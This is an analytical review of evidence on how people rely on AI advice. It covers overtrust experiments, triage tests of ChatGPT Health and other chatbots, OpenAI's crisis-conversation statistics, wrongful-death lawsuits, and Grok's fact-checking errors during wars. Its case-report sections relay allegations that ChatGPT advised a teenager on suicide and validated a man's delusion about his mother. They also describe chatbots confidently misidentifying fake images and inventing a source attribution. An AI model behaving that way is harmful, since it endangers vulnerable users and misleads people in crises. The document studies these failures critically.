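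The presence of other people may matter too. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes another research group's simulated evacuation, in which only about 12% of people followed the robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that in earlier simulations people often followed the crowd instead of the robot. The 2016 volunteers each faced the robot without a crowd to follow, which may partly explain why they all obeyed it.

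Wagner argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency, when fear impairs people's judgement. But it is difficult to stage a convincing emergency, and frightening people raises ethical problems, so his group has turned to virtual reality, as *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) explains. Virtual reality makes it easier to vary the emergency, but participants still know they can take off the headset.

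In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick described similar behaviour in a simulated flying task. Participants with an automated aid that was usually right missed events that it failed to report, and they followed some of its wrong recommendations even though accurate instruments contradicted them. The psychologists call this automation bias. Participants without the aid monitored the instruments better. Unlike the volunteers in the smoky hallway, those with the aid could have caught its mistakes by checking the reliable information in front of them.

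### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied decisions in which people had little but their own memory for checking a machine's advice. Participants imagined they were operating an armed drone. They saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, four with symbols marking enemies and four with symbols marking civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times without learning whether they had been right.

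The robot said that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random. It disagreed with participants half the time, regardless of who was right. Participants changed their answer in 58.3% of disagreements in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people, online). Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

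A robot that guesses does more harm here than its average accuracy suggests. Its opinion was right about half the time across all 12 rounds, but it could change people's minds only when it disagreed with them. People in the first experiment were initially right 72% of the time, so when the robot disagreed with them at random, it was right only about 28% of the time.

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people are "dramatically disposed to overtrust" unreliable AI. The accuracy losses are large, but participants had little chance to discover that the robot was guessing. A robot that was right 90% of the time, and made its mistakes independently of people who were right 72% of the time, would have disagreed with them in about four rounds out of 12, instead of six. Few people would notice that difference, especially if they didn't know their own accuracy.

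Participants who changed their answers had been 49% confident in them on average, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs. Participants were also more likely to change their answers if they rated the robot as intelligent, which suggests that they weren't merely being polite. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an expressive humanoid and in 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its opinion as text.

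The stakes were imaginary, although the instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The experiment also had no low-stakes version, so it can't show whether people follow a machine more when lives depend on the decision. In the earlier puzzle experiments, a time limit alone did not increase reliance.

### ChatGPT Health and 60 written cases

The researchers planned the robots' mistakes, so these studies can't show how often a working AI system gives bad advice in an emergency. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, using a product OpenAI had just launched for health questions. At the time, it ran on a small model, GPT-5-mini.

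The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with test results and measurements and one with only symptoms and history. Three physicians agreed on how urgently each patient needed care. The researchers then gave ChatGPT Health each of the 60 cases in 16 variants, producing 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether someone close to the patient downplayed the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

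Half the cases had a single right answer. ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the range and badly at both ends.

| Right level of care | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

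The physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half. ChatGPT Health gave acceptable advice in 81% of its 960 responses. Someone choosing a health chatbot by its average score would learn little about how well it recognises emergencies, because they account for only 64 of those responses. The average would have been 85% if ChatGPT Health had recognised every emergency and 78% if it had missed them all.

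The estimate for emergencies has a different weakness. Its 64 responses came from four cases covering only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of the 32 asthma responses and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses. In the asthma case, it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign, although four uses of an inhaler had brought only partial relief.

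After a referee raised concerns about the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses for these four conditions. The under-triage rate is 88% for asthma, 52% for the original emergencies and 17% for all six conditions together. None of these rates is an estimate for emergencies in general, because the conditions were not a random sample of the emergencies patients have.

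The 16 variants of each case don't make up for the small number of cases. If the 64 responses were independent, the margin of error would put the under-triage rate between about 39% and 64%, but they are mostly repetitions of the same four problems. One referee pointed out that the system "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations hardly affect its answers.

One variation, irrelevant reassurance about the symptoms, did affect the advice, but in this test it rarely made the advice unsafe. Among cases with two acceptable answers, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses when someone played down the symptoms and in 3.3% when nobody did. Most of these shifts stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable, since only about 3 of the 480 responses to such cases were less urgent than the lower acceptable level. Among clear cases that needed care within two days or sooner,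 playing down the symptoms did not measurably increase under-triage.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked whether ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-support message to people with suicidal thoughts. It did so in only 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, the message appeared in all 16 responses when the case contained only symptoms, and in none when it also contained normal laboratory results. Overall, the message appeared in 17% of the highest-risk responses, 24% of those at the next level and 6% of those with passive thoughts of suicide. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk", but these rates look erratic rather than inverted.

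### How often people would ask about an emergency

OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. A referee had similarly argued that most questions would be less urgent and that people in a true emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance. In their published reply, Ramaswamy and colleagues said that the tool is available day and night, that OpenAI's own health benchmark includes emergency referrals, and that a missed emergency can do severe harm.

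Both sides have a point, but they weight cases differently. Emergencies would count for little in a score weighted by use, but could count for more than everything else in one that also accounts for stakes. Mount Sinai cites an OpenAI figure that about 40 million people a day use the tool for health information. If one in 10,000 of them faced an emergency, that would be 4,000 people a day.

The harm also depends on how many of these people would have called an ambulance without the chatbot, which a test with written cases can't measure. People may be most likely to consult a chatbot when they aren't sure they are having an emergency, and that uncertainty is more likely with slowly worsening asthma than with a sudden stroke.

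### Does the test format create the failures?

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters using only the information in the message, even if it would normally ask questions first. They thought it would probably make at least as many errors with real patients, who would describe their problems less clearly. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) objected that a real chatbot can ask the patient for missing information.

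They gave the basic variant of each of the 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied the wording of the case (the original or a patient's own words with the same facts) and the form of the answer (a letter or ordinary prose). Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, converted the prose answers to the four-level scale.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
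|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The average over all cases varied by less than 6 percentage points, while under-triage of the emergencies varied by 33 points. ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same 60 basic cases, close to the newer models, and missed one of the four emergencies.

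Every prose answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the judges rated these answers "within 24–48 hours". Many were conditional plans. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models told patients to check their glucose and ketones at once and go to hospital if the levels were high or if they couldn't check them. A physician reviewed 23 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, and considered 20 safe.

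Prose answers sometimes score better. In a separate experiment with their own asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three models recommended emergency care in all 75 prose answers but in only 10 of 75 when they had to choose a letter. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers blamed the format instead of the models' ability. They withdrew this claim in the current version because a model may change its actual advice when the format changes, and the experiments can't distinguish that from a change in scoring.

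The reply makes a convincing case that 52% is not a stable failure rate, even for these four cases. It doesn't establish that ChatGPT Health was safe, since the researchers had no access to it. The asthma case without measurements was also a problem in every format. The newer models sent that patient straight to the emergency department in only 4 of 12 responses in the original format, and in none when they replied in prose to a message in the patient's own words. The reviewing physician doubted that the patient needed to go there at all, so these results may reflect a disagreement among doctors rather than a mistake by the models.

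A patient also has to do more with a conditional plan than with a letter. She has to find a meter, read it correctly and act on the result. Bean and colleagues found that people often failed to carry correct information from a chatbot's reply into their own decision, so some patients who need care may still stay home after getting an answer that a physician considers safe.

### Recognising an emergency and deciding what to do

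A chatbot can fail to send a patient to hospital because it doesn't recognise the danger, or because it requires too much certainty before recommending emergency care. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They asked models for the probability that each patient in Ramaswamy's cases needed emergency care, and asked in a separate conversation what the patient should do.

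Suppose that missing an emergency is k times as bad as sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. With probability p of an emergency, keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of p × k, and sending her to hospital has an expected cost of 1 − p. It is better to send her if

p > 1 / (1 + k)

If missing an emergency is 10 times as bad as raising a false alarm, a model should advise urgent action once the probability of an emergency exceeds about 9%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, that threshold is 50%. A model with accurate probabilities can therefore give bad advice if its threshold is too high.

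ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% while raising false alarms for 12% to 28% of the others. All the models were good at ranking patients by risk. They scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on the measure researchers used for Epic's sepsis model, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

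When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it sent roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital, without more false alarms. This suggests that much of the under-triage came from the threshold for sending people to hospital, but not all of it, because ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers couldn't reproduce the product's hidden instructions or test it directly.

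The main analysis uses the same four emergency cases, so its result of 94% to 100% is as fragile as the original 48%. A second analysis used a wider definition of emergency that covered 640 responses, including cases the physicians had considered borderline. The models still ranked patients well, with scores of 0.88 to 0.94. But the threshold varied between models, and even between settings of the same model that differed only in how much it reasoned before answering, so what a user gets by default is less predictable.

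### Psychiatric emergencies

A test of psychiatric advice produced nearly the reverse of the ChatGPT Health pattern. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbots in March and April 2026 on 112 fictional cases, a quarter of them emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. But they chose the right level of urgency in only 53% of responses overall, and in 763 of their 786 mistakes they recommended more urgent care than the case required.

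The average here understates how well the chatbots handled emergencies. A chatbot that told every user to seek help immediately would never miss an emergency, but it would be right in only 25% of these cases. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. That trade-off may be worthwhile, although needless alarms take up clinicians' time and could lead people to ignore the advice.

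The format made less difference than it did with Ramaswamy's cases. When Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the four-level scale and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the chatbots still recognised 96% of emergencies. But the wording of the messages probably made the task easier. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 15 chatbots tested, wrote them to include every relevant fact, with a median length of 564 words. A person in crisis may write one line and leave out the most important fact.

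The chatbots stated high confidence in 96% of responses, including all 23 missed emergencies, so their stated confidence would not have helped users spot the mistakes. They often identified that a patient was deteriorating badly but recommended a slower response because the patient had no active suicidal intent or wasn't currently violent.

The estimate is firmer with 28 emergency cases instead of four, but it is still uncertain. Its 95% range, which accounts for the similarity between responses to the same case, runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. When the researchers used clinicians' ratings to decide which cases were emergencies, the under-triage rate was 8.1%.

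Products can also perform differently on the same cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a test of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, on Ramaswamy's cases. The tool under-triaged 12.5% of the emergency responses. It under-triaged none when the case included measurements and 25% when the case contained only symptoms, which are often all a person at home can provide.

### Ten thousand hospital cases

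In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) avoided having only a few urgent cases by using the records of 10,030 emergency department visits. They compared two triage tools built on language models, one with added rules and one without. Each tool assigned patients a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, which the researchers compared with the level in the hospital's records.

Without added rules, the tool under-triaged 13.1% of all patients but 67.1% of those at level 1. The overall rate is much lower because most patients were less urgent. The tool placed nearly all of the under-triaged level-1 patients at level 2, and only 1.9% of all level-1 patients ended up two or more levels too low. A level-2 patient is still near the front of the queue and has staff nearby who may notice if she gets worse, so this mistake is less dangerous than telling someone at home to wait until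 tomorrow. The tool under-triaged 26.3% of patients with sudden neurological problems.

Adding rules made the results worse. The second tool under-triaged 29.8% of all patients and 85.1% of those at level 1, and it put 45.1% of level-1 patients at level 3 or lower. In a separate test, both tools assessed 40 cases 20 times each. The tool with the rules gave each case the same level every time, while the first tool sometimes changed its answer. A hospital choosing between them on consistency would therefore have picked the tool that under-triaged more of the sickest patients.

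## Case reports: reliance on chatbots in real crises

The emergencies in those triage tests were hypothetical. Evidence about real ones comes from a company's estimates of how many users show signs of crisis, court filings, and chatbot answers that researchers collected during wars and attacks. Much of it concerns cases that people noticed because something had gone wrong.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

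OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of a mental health crisis when they use ChatGPT. The estimates are from October 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

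OpenAI calls the last of these "emotional reliance", which refers to attachment to the chatbot, not to acting on its output. In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes hints and suicidal thoughts.

The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% is 560,000. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At that size, 0.15% would be at least 1.35 million people a week, but neither that update nor a longer one in May included new rates.

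OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure. As with the severe ratings in the study of Claude conversations, even a low rate of false alarms could make these figures much too high, while missed cases would make them too low.

These conversations would hardly affect a use-weighted score. If ChatGPT mishandled every message with signs of suicidal thinking, its average score across all messages would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points. Each such message would have to count about 2,000 times as much as an ordinary one for them to make up half the total weight.

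OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader found that 91% of the updated GPT-5's responses met OpenAI's guidelines, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations in which the model was likely to fail, so the 9% failure rate on this test is not the rate in ordinary use. There is also no fully agreed standard for a good response, since clinicians who rated models' responses on mental health agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

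### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many more messages it may give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

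A test of single short messages, such as the psychiatric test of 15 chatbots, can't detect this because every message starts a new conversation. Such a test also leaves out requests whose meaning depends on what came before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look ordinary by itself but very different after earlier signs of distress, which may even be in a separate conversation.

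Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a chatbot responds safely to 99% of risky messages and its failures are independent. Someone who sends one risky message has a 1% chance of getting an unsafe reply, while someone who sends 50 has a 39% chance of getting at least one. In practice, failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so fewer people would get an unsafe reply, but those people would get several.

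In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. In May 2026, it said that new training had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT also began to keep short, temporary notes about serious warning signs for use in later conversations. OpenAI reported that safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, when the warning signs were spread over several conversations.

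OpenAI did not publish the starting rates for these improvements. A 50% rise could be from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. A 50% rise from 95% would exceed 100%, so the May tests must have been harder than the October tests or have measured something else. All of them used test conversations, so they don't show whether the people who talk to ChatGPT longest also act on its answers most. If they do, weaker safeguards in long conversations would produce the negative covariance that lowers a reliance-weighted score.

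### Lawsuits over deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT advised him on how to end his life (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025).

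OpenAI replied in court in November that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

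The family's main allegation and OpenAI's count of referrals could both be true, because a chatbot can tell someone to seek help 100 times and also give harmful replies. The count doesn't show how many replies should have included a referral, or which replies he acted on. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what would have happened without the chatbot, but they don't settle it, because someone already at risk can be harmed further.

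No verdict had been reported by mid-October 2026. In February, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. In August, Ethan Schulman, the judge now in charge, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

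More suits followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four by private individuals and eight by state attorneys general. The organisation behind the private suits expects them to join the coordinated cases. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, and their examples of harm range from encouraging suicide and delusions to giving poor tax advice.

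In August 2025 a former technology worker who used ChatGPT killed his mother and then himself. A lawsuit described in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. The court has let that suit proceed, which is not a finding that the allegation is true. His mother's estate has a separate suit among the coordinated cases. If the allegations are right, a score that counted only what happens to users would leave out her death.

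Even if courts find that ChatGPT caused some of these deaths, lawsuits can't show how often this happens or whether the chatbot does more harm than good. Among the more than a million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, some will die by suicide even if ChatGPT has no influence on anyone. ChatGPT refers people to the 988 crisis line in the United States and to the Samaritans in Britain, and some users may be alive because it persuaded them to call. Those users have no reason to sue and may never tell anyone. OpenAI's published figures measure how often ChatGPT responds as intended, so they don't count these people either. A referral is a benefit only if it leads someone to get help they would not otherwise have sought.

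### Grok in the Israel-Iran war of 2025

During public crises, people also use chatbots to find out what is true. On the social network X, users can reply to a post and ask the platform's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is accurate. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 such requests in English to Grok and another chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. An earlier version of the same research, *@Grok Is This True?*, found that fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots on X.

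The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, studied Grok's answers at the start of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Grok posted 450,000 times over four days, and *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) covers the posts related to the conflict, about 130,000 in all. Nearly half of these were about misinformation and verification.

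An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok 353 times to ask about it, and Grok replied 312 times. At first, 31% of its replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3% named some other airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

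Grok's answers improved after a community note, a correction that X users write and rate, appeared under the post. X displays a note if enough raters with differing views find it helpful. Grok cited this one in 67 replies as evidence that the video was fake, but in some other replies it still described the footage as real.

In another case, Grok said that a fake video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv appeared to be real. It based this on accurate reports from CBS News, CNN and other outlets that Iranian missiles had struck the area. It was more consistent about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, saying in more than 170 replies that it could not verify the claim.

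These examples show what kinds of mistakes Grok made, but DFRLab did not estimate its accuracy over all 130,000 posts. The airport video drew attention partly because Grok's answers about it were inconsistent. The records also don't show how many people believed an answer, shared the video because of it, or made a decision about their own safety.

Grok looks less bad on a broader sample. On 188 posts that professional fact-checkers rated, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, according to figures that Wack and Warren cite. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how hard the posts were to judge. Indicator, a publication about online deception, says Grok may be right more often than wrong overall but strongly advises against trusting a single answer about fast-moving news or images of conflict.

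### Asking before the facts are known

Demand for answers rises at the start of a crisis, when reporters have confirmed little and rumours are spreading. A chatbot that searches the web may find only the rumour, or a true report about something similar. A researcher told NPR that, in a study they co-wrote, AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, summarises a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims, in which the models became more accurate when researchers gave them curated evidence.

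Suppose 300 people ask about a fake video, 200 of them before a correction appears and 100 after. If the chatbot is right 66% of the time before the correction and 96% afterwards, 228 of the 300 people (76%) get a right answer. A tester who asks the same question a week later will record 96% accuracy. Benchmarks usually consist of questions with settled answers, so they tend to measure accuracy after a correction has appeared.

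Wack and Warren examined a sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Among posts that had a community note written by volunteers, users had asked Grok about more than half before the first note was written. Raters then had to approve a note before X would display it.

From February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models neutral questions about claims it was about to debunk, then asked them again after publishing each article. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, some of which several models made at once. Of these, 33 came before publication, including 27 about images or videos, and 6 came after.

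Several cases concerned the war that began in 2026, in which the United States and Israel fought Iran. Grok and one Gemini model identified a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real. Grok misidentified a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as footage of Tel Aviv. Grok and ChatGPT both misidentified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT gave a street and a date. When an arson attack in London destroyed ambulances belonging to a Jewish charity, Grok identified an AI-generated image as a photograph of the scene.

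Grok corrected its answer about the ambulances after Full Fact published its article, and cited the article. All the models that had been wrong about a fake photograph from a damaged Ryanair plane also corrected their answers. But when asked again about a fake picture of people linking hands around a power plant in Iran, Grok still said it was genuine. In another case, Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then said he was not the mayor.

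Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so its count of 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. It also reached the models through a service for software developers, and Google objected that the Gemini models Full Fact used were out of date. When Google retested the claims on Gemini's website, the chatbot consistently debunked them, but by then the fact checks were available. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had given the models links to posts instead of the images or videos. This could explain some of the errors, since most of them were about pictures. Even so, when a chatbot can't access a picture, its answer should state that instead of identifying a location, such as a street in Tel Aviv.

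During the same war, X users asked Grok whether posts were genuine. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material but at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers, including ASL19's own service, Factnameh.

### True claims and false ones

Chatbots perform very differently on news tests depending on the questions. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims that were spreading online, and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found an average accuracy of 88.1% on questions about each day's news over two weeks.

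Which figure is closer to what users get depends on what they ask about. Wack and Warren found that Grok rated 51.4% of the posts people asked about as true, excluding posts on which it gave no clear verdict. A chatbot that called every post false would get a perfect score on a test made only of false claims, but it would be wrong about roughly half of what people asked. The 51.4% relies on Grok's own verdicts. When Wack and Warren checked a sample of these with Perplexity, it agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones.

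Many of these requests may not have been sincere. The language model that sorted them classified 24% as rhetorical or as containing no question, and some users tag Grok just to mock the original poster. The number of requests therefore overstates how many people wanted an answer, and is weak evidence of how many relied on one.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* also suggests that high accuracy creates a danger of its own, because people rely more on a system that is wrong 5% of the time than on one that is wrong 30% of the time. That is probably true, but it doesn't mean that the more accurate system misleads more people. If people followed every answer from the first system, the second would mislead fewer of them only if they followed fewer than one in six of its answers. This assumes that they ask both systems the same questions and can't tell which answers are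 wrong.

### Compared with what people would use instead

X offers no other check on most posts that people ask Grok about. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample displayed a community note. Someone who didn't ask Grok might have looked the claim up elsewhere or just believed it.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search engines, a likely alternative. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated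 the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than ordinary links.

NPR's test is the best evidence here that chatbots can help people during public crises, but it compares answers and doesn't measure what people do with them. NPR chose questions on which people might be misled, and Google objected that such questions are rare. Corrections also help only if readers notice them. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to a French magazine that had never reported it, and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

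## Statistical methods for estimating results under actual use

Usage records show what people ask an AI system, experiments show which answers they act on, and field trials show what results they get. To estimate a reliance-weighted score, an evaluator needs all three kinds of information for the same occasions, plus a judgement about how much each occasion matters.

### Measuring one decision at a time

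Suppose a company that sells tax software wants to know how well customers do when they rely on its chatbot. It first has to define an occasion of use. The company counts each tax return entry that a customer asks about, rather than each message, because a customer may send ten messages about one deduction.

Most of these occasions concern small sums, so the company then sorts them into small and large entries and takes a random sample of 200 from each group. It judges size from the customer's question, because the chatbot's advice can change the size of an entry. To see whether the customer acted on an answer, the company compares it with the finished return. An accountant then checks whether the answer was right.

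| | Small entries | Large entries |
|---|---|---|
| Occasions during the tax season | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Occasions in the sample | 200 | 200 |
| Answers in the sample that customers acted on | 80 | 160 |
| Right answers among these | 76 | 112 |

Each small entry in the sample stands for 45 real ones, and each large entry for 5. Customers therefore acted on an estimated 4,400 answers, of which 3,980 were right, for a score of 90.5%. Without this scaling, the score would be 188 out of 240, or 78.3%, because large entries are much more common in the sample than in ordinary use. The company also has to decide how much each size of entry matters. If a large entry matters 20 times as much as a small one, the score is 74.6%.

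To find out whether the chatbot helps, the company needs to know what customers would have entered without it. It could switch the chatbot off for randomly chosen customers after they have typed their questions. It should then compare all entries in the two groups, not only those where customers followed the chatbot, because customers choose which answers to follow.

Suppose customers get 92% of small entries right with the chatbot and 90% without it, but 72% of large entries with it and 78% without it. Over 9,000 small entries and 1,000 large ones, customers using the chatbot get 180 more small entries right and 60 fewer large ones. They are worse off overall if a large entry matters more than three times as much as a small one. Establishing such differences takes large samples. Each group would need more than about 1,600 small entries for the margin of error on the 2-point gain to be smaller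 than the gain.

Some companies already collect part of this information. GitHub Copilot suggests code while programmers type, and its developers can see which suggestions people accept. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how the developers compare new models with old ones on randomly chosen users. In one experiment, users accepted fewer suggestions from a combined model than from the existing setup, so the developers trained the combined model further. Acceptance data show which suggestions people acted on, but an accepted suggestion can still contain incorrect code.

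### Reweighting an existing benchmark

Checking outcomes one by one is slow, so an evaluator may prefer to reuse existing benchmark results. The evaluator weights each case by its category's share of real use divided by that category's share of the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 800 exam questions and 200 requests for advice, while users ask for advice half the time. Each exam question gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each request for advice gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5.

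A model that is right on 90% of the exam questions and 70% of the requests for advice scores 86% on the benchmark, but its use-weighted score is 80%. To get a reliance-weighted score, the evaluator also multiplies each weight by how often people act on that kind of answer and, optionally, by the stakes.

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) applies reweighting to programming benchmarks. The method estimates how common each kind of prompt is in an old benchmark and a new one, then uses the old results to predict a model's score on the new one without running any code. It assumes that a given model's average performance depends only on the mix of prompts. That is reasonable for a model working alone, but people can ask the same questions and follow different answers, as the Kenyan business owners did.

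Reweighting can't make up for missing cases. If a benchmark contains no requests for advice, calculating their weight would mean dividing by their share of the benchmark, which is zero. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) states that, to estimate a failure rate, a test must have some chance of including every input on which the model could fail in real use. The test cases of each kind must also resemble the real ones. Reweighting the exam questions would not correct for the symptoms that people left out in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, because the exam questions always included them.

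A reweighted score also needs a margin of error that matches what the score estimates. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are less certain, so a clear difference between two models on the benchmark may not be clear for that population. Anyone using a benchmark to estimate results in actual use needs the wider margin of error.

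### The cost of unequal weights

When a few cases carry much of the weight, the score depends heavily on luck in those cases. Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The blog Healthcare Economist describes the effective sample size as the approximate size of an equally weighted sample with the same precision. Suppose a test has 950 cases with a weight of 1 and 50 with a weight of 20. The weights add up to 1,950 and their squares to 20,950. Dividing the square of the first total by the second gives an effective sample size of about 180, although the test has 1,000 cases. If the score is around 90%, the weighting increases its margin of error from 1.9 to 4.4 percentage points. A mistake on one of the heavily weighted cases lowers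 the score by about one percentage point.

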